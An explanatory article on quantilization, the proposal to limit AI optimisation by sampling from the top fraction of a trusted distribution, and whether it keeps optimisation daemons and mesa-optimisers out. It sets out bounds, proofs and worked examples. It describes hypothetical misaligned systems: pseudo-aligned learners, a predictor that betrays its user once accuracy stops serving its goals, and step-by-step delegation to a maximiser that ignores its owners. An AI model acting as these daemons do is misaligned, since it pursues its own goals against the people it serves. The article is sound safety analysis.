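# Does quantilization prevent daemons? The conditions under which limited optimisation keeps unwanted optimisers out

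## What daemons and quantilizers are

Quantilization is a proposed way of limiting how hard an artificial intelligence optimises. An ordinary optimiser picks the option with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that its designers trust, keeps the best-scoring fraction (the top one per cent, say) and picks at random from that fraction. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*.

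An optimisation daemon is an optimiser with its own aims that arises inside another optimisation process or is produced by one. The literature on daemons is largely informal, and mostly blames them on heavy optimisation. No known theorem shows that quantilizers prevent daemons, though they seem a natural defence because they optimise less heavily than maximisers. Taylor proved a short inequality about how often a quantilizer makes a given choice. Whether the inequality constrains a daemon depends on where in the system the daemon would arise.

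### Natural selection as the standard example

A process applies optimisation pressure when it repeatedly keeps the candidates that do well on some measure and drops the others. Dog breeding applies it to dogs, and training applies it to a neural network's parameters. Eliezer Yudkowsky's classic example, from *Optimization daemons* on the explanatory wiki Arbital, is natural selection, which kept the DNA sequences that left the most copies. In one lineage, selection eventually produced DNA that specified brains able to compare plans and pursue goals. At first these goals correlated well with reproductive fitness, which is how the brains came to exist. Then the brains began to create and share ideas, their capabilities grew very fast, and the correlation became unreliable. On this account, humans are daemons of natural selection.

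Yudkowsky uses "crystallisation" to describe heavy pressure on a system turning it into an optimiser. He worries most about new optimisers that are powerful, that surpass the process that made them, or that have different goals. For an AI, he imagines a general system that optimises one of its internal components very hard, until a daemon emerges from the component and takes over. The daemon tries to maximise some quantity that used to correlate with the amount of free memory but has nothing to do with the AI's purpose.

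Humans turned out kinder than natural selection, but Yudkowsky argues that this one case gives little reason to expect a similarly humane result from an AI. He appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

The idea of daemons predates the term. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai posted to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003, and dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016. Taylor wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017, a year after her quantilizer paper.

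### Four conditions for keeping daemons out

Wherever a system applies optimisation pressure, Yudkowsky wants at least one of these conditions to hold:

1. The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and the designers know this reliably.
2. The search space is too restricted to contain a daemon, however hard the search pushes.
3. The AI understands optimisation and daemons well enough to avoid building, outside itself, mechanisms that do their own reasoning.
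4. The AI creates only subagents that share all of its goals and safety properties.

Weak pressure and a restricted search space matter most for quantilizers, because a designer can arrange both without relying on the AI's own judgement. Around 2016, Yudkowsky thought that the pressure in all existing systems seemed too weak to create daemons, though not "knowably" so. His remark is no evidence about the far larger systems that developers have trained since. Knowing that the pressure is too weak is difficult, because a designer who has never seen a daemon still doesn't know how much pressure would create one.

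His example of a restricted search space is neural networks with three layers, no recurrent connections and fewer than a trillion neurons. He thought such a network would probably never give rise to a daemon, no matter how hard anyone optimised it. It passes its input through a few fixed steps, which leaves little room for a search over plans. At the opposite extreme, a space of general programs contains every optimiser anyone could write. Much of what people want from advanced AI may need a space closer to that end, so restricting the space could rule it out.

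The other two conditions require more of the AI. If designers forbid it to build one type of daemon, it may settle on the closest design that the rule doesn't cover, which Arbital classes as a "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For subagents, Yudkowsky describes an AI that has low impact, optimises softly and stops when someone presses a shutdown button. Any reasoning systems it creates would have to be equally restrained, obey the same button, and avoid optimising too hard in combination with the AI. Quantilization is one attempt to define soft optimisation precisely.

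### Mesa-optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave machine learning a narrower and more exact term. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

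Training algorithms pass the test, since they search through settings of a network's parameters for those that do well on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and its objective the base objective. Sometimes the network it finds passes the test too, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the plan whose predicted result it rates highest. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, taking *mesa* as the Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*. Programmers write down the base objective, but the network's own objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever objective happened to produce good performance in training.

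The two objectives can agree throughout training but differ in new situations. Suppose a learner is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. Aiming for doors and aiming for red things then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the learner may competently head for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective matches the base objective on past data but not elsewhere.

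"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the older framework of optimisation daemons potentially misleading and aims to replace it. The paper says the word "daemon" carries "anthropomorphic connotations" because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution. The word suggests a creature living inside the machine. In the paper's account, the mesa-optimiser is the whole network, running a certain kind of algorithm, and it need not contain a smaller agent. The base optimiser is not a mind that decides to create a helper. The paper still uses evolution as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that mesa-optimisers can arise, but says the comparison will probably not hold up under close scrutiny.

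The objection is a good one for trained networks, but the broader word is still useful because a quantilizer may have nothing to do with training. Its options might be business plans, one of which sets up an automated company with goals of its own. That company would be a daemon but not a mesa-optimiser, since no training process selected it. LessWrong's *Mesa Optimization* lists "Optimization Daemons" as an earlier name for the same concept, which is close enough for most purposes but would obscure this distinction. Not every mesa-optimiser is a daemon either, because one whose objective agrees robustly with the base objective is hardly unwanted, even though nobody planned it.

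In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. They were confident that systems at the time did not produce dangerous ones, but said nobody knew whether future systems would. This uncertainty matters for quantilizers because their guarantee requires a figure for how common the harmful options are.

### How a quantilizer chooses

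Taylor was working on a different problem from daemons. A designer can rarely write down everything that matters, so the AI receives a proxy score, a measurable objective that may leave important things out. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. Designers now call such failures specification gaming. In a real but harmless case, a reinforcement learner playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners steered in a small circle to hit the same boost again and again, and never finished the race.

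A quantilizer relies on its base distribution to account for whatever the score omits. MIRI suggests, as one possibility, weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Suppose the task is to reduce deaths from cancer. One way to raise the score is to increase deaths from some other disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. People almost never do this on purpose, so the base distribution gives it a tiny probability, and a quantilizer is correspondingly unlikely to choose it, however well it scores.

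The formal definition needs four ingredients: a set of options, a base distribution D over them, a proxy score U, and a fraction q that is greater than 0 and at most 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's definition for a finite list. Arrange the options by score. Find the threshold, which is the lowest score such that all the options above it have a combined base probability of no more than q. The quantilizer then chooses option a with probability Q(a), where

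- Q(a) = D(a)/q if a lies above the threshold;
- Q(a) = whatever probability remains, if a is the option at the threshold;
- Q(a) = 0 if a lies below it.

Suppose a quantilizer with q set to 10 per cent chooses among four options, whose base probabilities are 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent in rising order of score. It divides the best option's base probability of 5 per cent by q, which gives that option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The second-best option is at the threshold and gets the remaining 50 per cent. The quantilizer never chooses the other two. It picks the best option ten times as often as the base distribution does, and the second-best a little over three times as often.

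Carey allows tied options to be put in any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the probability among options tied at the threshold in proportion to their base probabilities. Nothing below depends on this choice.

At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, which amounts to imitation. As q shrinks towards zero, it optimises more strongly and approaches a maximiser, but it can still choose only options that have some probability under the base distribution.

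The fraction q controls the optimisation pressure and the base distribution controls the search space, which are the two Arbital conditions that matter most here. Each halving of q adds one bit of selection, meaning that it can double an option's probability, so q = 0.01 applies about 6.6 bits. If the base distribution gives no probability to any daemon, no value of q can produce one. In most realistic base distributions, daemons are possible but presumably rare, so the question is how much pressure can be applied before a daemon of a given rarity is likely to be selected.

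Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy score differed from the true measure of performance. In a version of Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. On every task, a system trained to maximise the proxy reached a high proxy score but did badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at Hopper, where a one-legged figure has to move forward, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from recorded human play, so they only approximated the formal definition. The experiments are evidence about specification gaming, and none of them contained a daemon. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than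 a design somebody could build.

### The 1/q bound

A quantilizer might help against daemons only because it chooses no option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. An option a above the threshold meets this bound exactly, since Q(a) = D(a)/q. The option at the threshold gets the probability left over from those above it. Together, these options have a base probability of at least q, so if the threshold option also received its full D(a)/q, the total would be at least 1. The probability left for it is therefore at most D(a)/q.

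To extend this to a set X of options, add up the probabilities of its members:

Q(X) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ D(a)/q = D(X)/q, summing over the options in X.

To extend it to a cost, let c(a) be zero or positive for every option and weight the sum by it:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q, summing over all options.

Here E_Q[c] is the expected cost of an option the quantilizer chooses, and E_D[c] is the expected cost of one drawn directly from the base distribution. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times that. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better on the proxy score under the same limit on costs.

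Suppose that the harmful options together have a base probability of one in a million. The bound gives these ceilings:

| q | Largest possible increase | Ceiling on the chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 times | 1, so no limit at all |

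When q is one in a million, the slice of the distribution that the quantilizer keeps is exactly as large as the harmful set, so the whole slice might be harmful. To guarantee that the chance of harm is at most δ, q must therefore be at least D(X)/δ. This minimum is easy to calculate when D(X) is known, but nobody knows D(X) for daemons.

The true chance of selecting a harmful option can be far below the ceiling. If all the harmful options score below the threshold, the quantilizer discards them and the chance is zero. The chance equals the ceiling when they all score above the threshold. It is prudent to assume this for daemons, because a daemon that gains from being selected has a reason to score well.

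The guarantee requires costs to be zero or positive. Suppose two options are equally likely, one with a hidden cost of 1 and the other with a hidden benefit of 1, so the base distribution's expected cost is 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps only the better-scoring option. If that is the costly one, the expected cost rises to 1, even though 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost is still 0. Carey derives a weaker bound for cases where hidden effects can also be good. If the base distribution loses at most k on average from whatever the score omits, and no hidden benefit exceeds c, then the quantilizer's expected loss is at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With k = c = 1 and q = 0.01, the limit is 199, compared with 100 if hidden effects could never be good. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

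Carey's *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition for why k might be small. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes that they often make, so a base distribution drawn from the teacher's own behaviour should contain few of the unmentioned failures. MIRI notes that this reasoning fails if ordinary actions themselves tend to have very high or very low value because of long chains of unforeseen consequences. The bound is then a multiple of an already large cost.

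The derivation does not use the proxy score, so the limit on how often a quantilizer chooses an option holds even if the ranking is careless, biased or made by an enemy, provided that the scoring process does nothing except return scores. The derivation also does not use what an option contains. If two programs have the same base probability and the same score, a quantilizer chooses them equally often, even if one is a plain lookup table and the other is a planner waiting for a chance to act on its own goals.

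### Where the daemon sits

The option a search selects may itself be a daemon when the options are programs, predictors or networks. Paul Christiano gives an example in *Open question*, a post about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. Someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, to use it for future predictions. The search may find a reasoner with goals in the world, which predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive. When conditions change and accuracy no longer serves its goals, it begins to make "predictions" that help it at the user's expense.

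Christiano says he does not know whether this is a problem in practice. He is fairly convinced that it is a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every possible program. He suspects that it is not a problem when a search selects purely for computational efficiency, since a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning about whether to predict well and just predict. He has no proof, and one obstacle is that a daemon's workings might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit from it.

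The 1/q bound applies directly to Christiano's case. If X is the set of daemons among the candidate programs, a quantilizer selects a daemon with probability at most D(X)/q, so the bound depends on how common daemons are among those programs. Past accuracy cannot distinguish daemons from honest programs, because daemons have predicted just as well.

A daemon may instead be inside whatever supplies the options. Taylor's post *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. If the aliens are better engineers, asking them is more likely to produce a working rocket. But their design may include robots programmed to pursue the aliens' values once the rocket arrives.

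Taylor turns the story into a small formal model. A design is a string of digits, and the rocket works only if a hash function (a scrambling function that is impractical to reverse) turns the string into one that begins with a hundred zeros. The first digit determines whether the design is treacherous. The alien adviser knows two working designs, one honest and one treacherous. The agent knows none but can check any design it receives. The agent cares more about having a working rocket than about avoiding treachery, so the adviser offers only the treacherous design, and the agent checks it and accepts. If the agent knew everything the adviser knows, it could ignore the advice and choose the honest design.

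Replacing the agent with a quantilizer requires an awkward choice of base distribution. If the base distribution is random strings, only about one in 10³⁰ works, so at q = 0.01 the quantilizer almost certainly produces no rocket. If it is the adviser's proposals, the quantilizer produces a working rocket, but every working proposal carries the robots. The inequality holds in both cases, but in the second the base probability of getting the robots is already close to 1, because the daemon shaped the distribution before any selection took place. The 1/q bound therefore limits a daemon that can only corrupt the scores, but gives no useful protection against one that writes the proposals.

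The robots on the rocket also illustrate the remaining possibility, in which the chosen action builds a daemon out in the world. The action itself may be only a blueprint or an instruction, with no optimiser in it until someone carries it out. MIRI considers this kind of action in reply to an old objection to AI systems that aim for "good enough" results, which is that building a powerful maximiser and letting it do the job is an excellent way to get such results. If this delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely choose it, because its probability of doing so is at most 1/q times the base probability.

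Whether people would find building a daemon bizarre depends on the base distribution, and may change over time. Among actions typical of a nineteenth-century shopkeeper, constructing an autonomous optimiser has practically zero probability. A distribution that imitates machine-learning engineers gives a high probability to training a large network, since they do it every week. If some of those networks turn out to be daemons, building one is an ordinary action in that distribution, and a quantilizer may choose it often while staying far below the limit.

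## One choice: when a quantilizer could hand control to a maximiser

Suppose an AI makes one decision and then stops. It has to choose a plan for cutting a factory's energy bill. Most of the plans adjust the heating or move work to hours when energy is cheaper. A few involve writing an unrestricted maximiser and giving it control of the factory to do the job. That maximiser would be a daemon, since it would pursue the proxy score at the expense of anything else the owners care about.

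A satisficer, meaning an agent that accepts any option that reaches a fixed score, has no protection against such plans. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli model a satisficer as choosing with equal probability among the options that reach that score. If 20 plans reach it and five of them delegate to a maximiser, the satisficer delegates a quarter of the time, however unusual those five plans are. A quantilizer also takes account of how common a plan is in its base distribution, which is why Taylor claims that it will rarely delegate if delegation is rare there.

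The smaller q is, the rarer delegation has to be. A competent maximiser should get a better proxy score than any ordinary plan, so the delegating plans probably rank at the top, where quantilization multiplies their probability by 1/q, the most the bound allows. At q = 0.01, a base probability of 0.2 per cent would then become 20 per cent, and 1 per cent would become certainty. The base probability has to include every way of delegating to a maximiser, such as hiring a contractor to build one, renting one from another company, or rewriting the AI's own code.

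Other soft optimisers lack this cap. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models rising optimisation power with a Boltzmann optimiser, which starts from a base distribution and favours each option by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In an example with four states, the two best states become more likely at a power of 1, but only the best does at a power of 10. Suppose delegation has a base probability of one in a million and a score of 30, and every other plan scores 0. At a power of 1, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the weight of delegation by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, and delegates almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 delegates once in 10,000 decisions, whether the score is 30 or three million.

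### Why no other rule does better

Taylor's optimality theorem, which Carey restates and proves, applies when the designer knows that the hidden cost c(a) is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most k, but not which options carry the cost. Under those assumptions, no rule gets a higher expected proxy score than a quantilizer without a higher worst-case cost.

The proof starts by finding the worst case for an arbitrary rule S, which chooses option a with probability S(a). Let t be the largest value of S(a)/D(a) over all the options. Then S(a) ≤ tD(a) everywhere, so

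E_S[c] ≤ t·E_D[c] ≤ tk.

An adversary can reach this limit by assigning a cost of k/D(a*) to the option a* with the largest ratio and zero cost to every other option. The average cost under the base distribution is then exactly k, and the expected cost of the rule is S(a*)·k/D(a*) = tk.

To keep the worst case down to k/q, a rule must therefore satisfy S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option, which limits how much probability each option can have. A quantilizer gets the highest score within these limits by giving the best option as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other rule within the limits gives probability to some option while a better or equally good one is below its limit, so moving probability to that better or equal option can't lower the score. A rule that gives any probability to an option outside the base distribution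 has no finite worst case.

The four options in the earlier example have base probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. If their scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, always choosing the second-best option earns 3, with a worst-case cost of k/0.15, or about 6.7k. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 has the same worst-case cost, but it chooses the best option a third of the time and the second-best otherwise, for an average score of 3.33. It does better because it randomises, whereas a rule that always chooses one option incurs the whole of any hidden cost that option has. Methods that maximise a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour have the same weakness. Carey points out that when options form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so a method that picks just one has no limit on its losses.

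Subtracting the worst-case cost from the expected score shows how small q should be. With k = 0.1, the four options give these figures:

| q | Expected proxy score | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The best choice is q = 0.2. If k were 1, plain imitation would have the best guarantee, 0.75. For larger values of k, the guarantee can be negative at every q, and then it is better to do nothing.

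The theorem assumes that the designer doesn't know which plans delegate. A designer who did know could delete them. If the designer only suspects that the proxy becomes less trustworthy as scores rise, it is sometimes best to discard the very top of the distribution as well as the bottom. Delegating plans are probably at the top, so this could remove them, but it also removes the best honest plans, and it works only if the discarded portion is large enough to contain every delegating plan.

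*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an online essay about randomised choice, gives what it describes as a standard objection to any agent that randomises. If an agent sometimes takes actions that its own utility function ranks below the best, it has an incentive to rewrite itself to remove the randomness. It would then be delegating to a successor that is a maximiser. The objection is serious for an agent that is a maximiser underneath and uses a quantilizer for only some of its decisions. If the quantilizer also decides whether to rewrite the code, rewriting is one more option, and the usual limit applies to it.

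A reader's comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* sketches a way to make the randomness stable. Suppose the agent judges a distribution over actions by its worst expected result across a set of utility functions. Any single action scores badly because some function in the set drops sharply there, but spreading the choice over many actions smooths out the drops. Randomising is then best by the agent's own standard, so the agent has no reason to stop. The agent's goals now include a worst-case choice of utility function, which plays the role of the adversary in Taylor's proof.

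### Costs with a limit, and costs that can be negative

Hidden effects can also be good, and there may be a limit on how good or how bad they can be. Carey works out which rule has the best guarantee in each case, still assuming that the base distribution loses at most k on average.

| Hidden effects | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a known limit, losses don't | A quantilizer |
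| Losses have a known limit, benefits don't | A maximiser or plain imitation |
| Neither has a known limit | Plain imitation |

If no option can lose more than L, a maximiser guarantees at least the highest proxy score minus L, and imitation guarantees at least the base distribution's average score minus k. No quantilizer can guarantee more than the better of these two, because an adversary can put an enormous hidden benefit on an option that the quantilizer discards. That benefit keeps the base distribution's average acceptable even if every option the quantilizer keeps loses the full L. In the example with four options, if k is 0.1 and L is 0.5, the maximiser guarantees 3.5, imitation 1.65, and a quantilizer with q = 0.2 only 2.75. If L is 5, the maximiser's guarantee falls to −1 and the quantilizer's to −1.75, so imitation has the best guarantee.

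A limit on losses is plausible in a sealed setting, such as a video game where the worst result is a lost game. It is a poor assumption for delegation, because nobody knows a limit to the damage an unrestricted maximiser could do with real equipment. Any departure from the base distribution chooses some option more often and another less often. If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, an adversary can put a huge loss on the first option and a balancing benefit on the second, so only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

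A general-purpose AI may well be in that position, since ordinary actions can have vast remote effects, good or bad. The case for quantilizing is better when the task needs only somewhat better than human performance. The score and the human examples must also together cover everything important, and the quantilizer must not make large, unforeseen benefits rarer.

These difficulties concern the total value of the outcome. They do not affect the limit on how often a quantilizer delegates, because that limit is derived without using costs. A quantilizer can therefore be very unlikely to build a maximiser even without a guarantee that it will do good on balance.

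### Choosing too much or too little

Even when hidden costs are never negative, a quantilizer does well only if q suits how good and bad options are spread across the scores. Suppose a representative million plans for the factory includes 990,000 mediocre ones, 9,990 that are good and safe, and ten that delegate to a maximiser and outscore all the rest. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps 500,000 plans, 98 per cent of them mediocre. At q = 0.01, it keeps all the good plans and the ten dangerous ones, so it picks a good plan 99.9 per cent of the time. At q = 0.00001, it keeps only the ten dangerous plans.

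No choice of q helps if every high-scoring plan is harmful, because then the proxy itself is bad. Choosing from all the options whose scores are close to the highest, rather than from the top fraction of the distribution, may not help either. That rule is less likely to include mediocre plans, but if delegation scores far above ordinary plans, it may exclude everything except delegation.

A more promising remedy is to make safe success easy. For example, the task might be to make one paperclip, with a score that stops rising after one, and the designers might leave suitable metal and tools within the AI's reach. People can see how to make a paperclip with that equipment, so many safe plans should work. If 30 per cent of the base distribution succeeds, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 succeeds every time. If delegation has a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer then delegates with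 a probability of at most about one in 300,000. The designers still have to judge correctly that the safe plans work.

### Short recipes for a maximiser

In November 2021, a LessWrong contributor argued that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimiser with a limit on output length. This is the strongest objection to relying on quantilizers in a single decision, because a short output can have very large effects.

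If every strategy is written as a string of at most n bits, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strategies, counting the empty string. If the base distribution gives each the same probability, that probability is slightly above 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ keeps less probability than the best strategy has on its own, so it always chooses that strategy or one that ties with it, which makes it a perfect optimiser over short strategies. The result is much the same if the base distribution also includes longer strategies but favours short ones, except that q has to be smaller by a constant factor.

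The converse argument uses a pseudo-random generator, a short program that produces random-looking numbers, to list strategies sampled from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the best 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so one very probably appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Writing down its position takes about n bits, plus a fixed number for the generator and the instruction to carry out that entry. A perfect optimiser with an output limit of that length can therefore score at least as well as the quantilizer.

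One short strategy is to go to a computer, type in a certain program and run it. If the program is a maximiser, limiting the output's length does not limit what happens afterwards. The LessWrong contributor considered quantilizers a failure for this reason, since MIRI researchers had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and were not satisfied with that approach.

The equivalence is about scores, and it doesn't show that a quantilizer and a short-output optimiser are equally dangerous at every setting. Suppose the shortest recipe for a maximiser is 40 bits long, which gives it a base probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹².

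| q | Bits of selection | Ceiling on the chance of choosing the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | about 1 in 11 billion |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | about 1 in a million |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 30 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 2⁻³⁷ | 37 | 1 in 8 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 40 | 1, so no protection |

At q = 0.01 the danger is negligible. Each halving of q doubles the ceiling on the probability of choosing the recipe, and at q = 2⁻⁴⁰ the quantilizer chooses it with certainty if it has the highest score. Forty bits is only an illustration, since it encodes just five characters of ordinary text. The real length depends on the encoding and on what existing software a short command could call. There may also be thousands of recipes, and their probabilities add up.

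Whether this objection matters in practice depends on how hard the task is. If a direct solution has a base probability of 2⁻³⁰, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻³⁰ always finds something at least as good, and its chance of using the 40-bit recipe is at most about one in 1,000. If the direct solution has a base probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, the recipe is about 1,000 times as common, so a quantilizer that selects hard enough to find the direct solution reliably will find the recipe first. The recipe can stay the same length for every task, while direct solutions tend to get rarer as tasks get harder. Delegation therefore becomes more dangerous on the hard tasks for which people would most want a powerful AI.

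### What human actions protect, and what they cost

One reply is to use a base distribution of human actions. The probability of delegation then depends on what people tend to do, so a short description no longer makes it likely. For example, "Give away your house and walk to the sea" is a short instruction, but very few people do it.

This reply keeps the equivalence with a short-output optimiser but changes which strategies count as short. An efficient code for human behaviour gives common actions short names and rare actions long ones, so an action with probability 2⁻ⁿ has a name of about n bits. A quantilizer over human actions resembles a perfect optimiser that can use only short names in that code. It is safe from delegation if building a maximiser has a much longer name than solving the task directly.

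Limiting optimisation in this way makes an agent less useful. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer performs like a random pick from the best 1 per cent of human attempts. MIRI accepts that an agent which avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of the benefits of superhuman AI along with some of the risks. If one human attempt in a billion achieves the desired result, a quantilizer needs q to be about 10⁻⁹ to achieve it every time. The base probability of delegation must then be at most 10⁻¹² to cap the quantilizer's chance of delegating at one in 1,000.

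Nobody could confirm so small a frequency by watching people. If an observer records N independent actions and sees no delegation, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its frequency is about 3/N. Confirming a frequency below 10⁻¹² would therefore take around three trillion observations, so the designers would have to rely on a theory of human behaviour. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since finding one action in the best billionth takes about a billion draws on average. Replacing the sampling with a more efficient search would add another optimisation process in which a daemon could arise.

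Taylor suggests a partial solution, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designers pick a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have little impact and allow it a larger impact elsewhere. This could recover some of the benefits of maximising without a proportional increase in harm. It would guard against delegation only if the restricted domain covered the creation of new optimisers and the designers could recognise one.

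### Power-seeking with a uniform base distribution

Turner and Tadepalli proved a result that seems to count directly against quantilizers. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its objective can switch its choices from one set of outcomes to another. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser stays alive under four of them, because Pac-Man survives in two of the three outcomes.

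Their general result compares a small set of outcomes A with a larger set B that contains n copies of A, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B. For any objective, at least n times as many rearrangements of its utilities among the outcomes make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. The result covers maximisers, minimisers, satisficers, Boltzmann choosers, best-of-n selection and quantilizers with any q. Staying alive and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes reachable, so Turner and Tadepalli conclude that retargetable agents tend to seek power. This tendency is a count over objectives, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular AI with a particular objective will seek power.

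For quantilizers, the proof assumes that the base distribution is uniform over the available "outcome lotteries", which are probability distributions over outcomes. Much of the tendency to survive comes from this assumption, before any selection takes place. Even at q = 1, where the objective has no influence, Pac-Man survives two times out of three, because two of the three equally likely outcomes are survival.

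A different base distribution can reverse it. If death has a base probability of 98 per cent and the cherry and the apple have 1 per cent each, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 survives at most 4 per cent of the time, whatever the utilities. MIRI similarly claims that a quantilizer is less likely to converge on actions such as seizing resources or building a maximiser if those actions are bizarre under its base distribution. The theorem doesn't contradict this, since a distribution under which some actions are bizarre is not uniform.

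A uniform distribution over outcomes is also very different from random behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. Someone who turns the wheel at random soon crashes, whereas reaching any destination on the map takes a working car, fuel and a competent driver. A designer who treats all final outcomes as equally likely, perhaps for lack of a good model of human behaviour, therefore starts from a distribution in which gaining power is common, so the 1/q bound gives little protection against it.

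## Many choices in a row: how the guarantee weakens over a long task

Running a factory takes a long series of decisions, each made in a situation that earlier decisions helped to create. The simplest way to extend quantilization to such a task is to quantilize each step separately, using a base distribution over what a person might do next.

Every step then obeys the 1/q bound, but the bounds multiply. The probability of a sequence of T actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If D(a₂ | a₁) is the base probability of action a₂ after a₁ has happened, then

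Q(a₁, a₂, …) = Q(a₁) · Q(a₂ | a₁) · … ≤ D(a₁)/q · D(a₂ | a₁)/q · … = D(a₁, a₂, …)/qᵀ.

The quantilizer can therefore choose a whole sequence up to (1/q)ᵀ times as often as the base distribution does. With q = 0.1 and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ times. Each step applies at most about 3.3 bits of selection, but all 20 together can apply up to about 66.

This much selection can produce a daemon from ordinary steps. Suppose the AI makes one change to the factory's software each week. It gives a scheduling program access to the machine logs, then lets the program adjust its own settings, then lets it order spare parts and start other programs. After 20 weeks, the scheduler makes long-range plans to cut the energy bill and ignores everything else the owners care about. An engineer would make each change about one time in ten, given the changes before it, so the full sequence has a base probability of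 10⁻²⁰. But if each change is the best-scoring option in its week, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is certain to make all 20 and so build the daemon.

The bound grows much more slowly for other kinds of harm. If one action is enough to cause the harm, and its base probability is at most p at every step, then its total probability over T steps is at most Tp/q. With p at one in a million, q = 0.1 and 20 steps, that is at most one in 5,000. Taylor considered a series of independent games in which the scores and the hidden costs add up. The expected total cost is then at most 1/q times the base distribution's total, however many games there are.

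Both results need assumptions that a long task tends to break. Games are not independent if one move changes what the next move can do. The figure for p has to hold in every situation the AI reaches, including those its own earlier choices created. After a hundred unusually good choices in a row, the AI may be in a situation that no person in the records has faced, so the base distribution there is guesswork.

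A designer could compensate by selecting less strongly at each step. The last column of this table shows the q each step would need to keep the multiplier for the whole sequence at 100.

| Steps | Largest multiplier when every step uses q = 0.1 | q per step for a total multiplier of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.955 |

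Over 100 steps, the AI could discard only the worst 4.5 per cent of actions each time, which is close to plain imitation.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

The alternative is to quantilize over policies, which are rules that specify what to do in every situation the task might produce. The AI draws one policy from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of policies and follows it to the end. Because it selects only once, any sequence of actions is at most 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, the probability of the 20 software changes that built the daemon goes from 10⁻²⁰ to at most 10⁻¹⁹.

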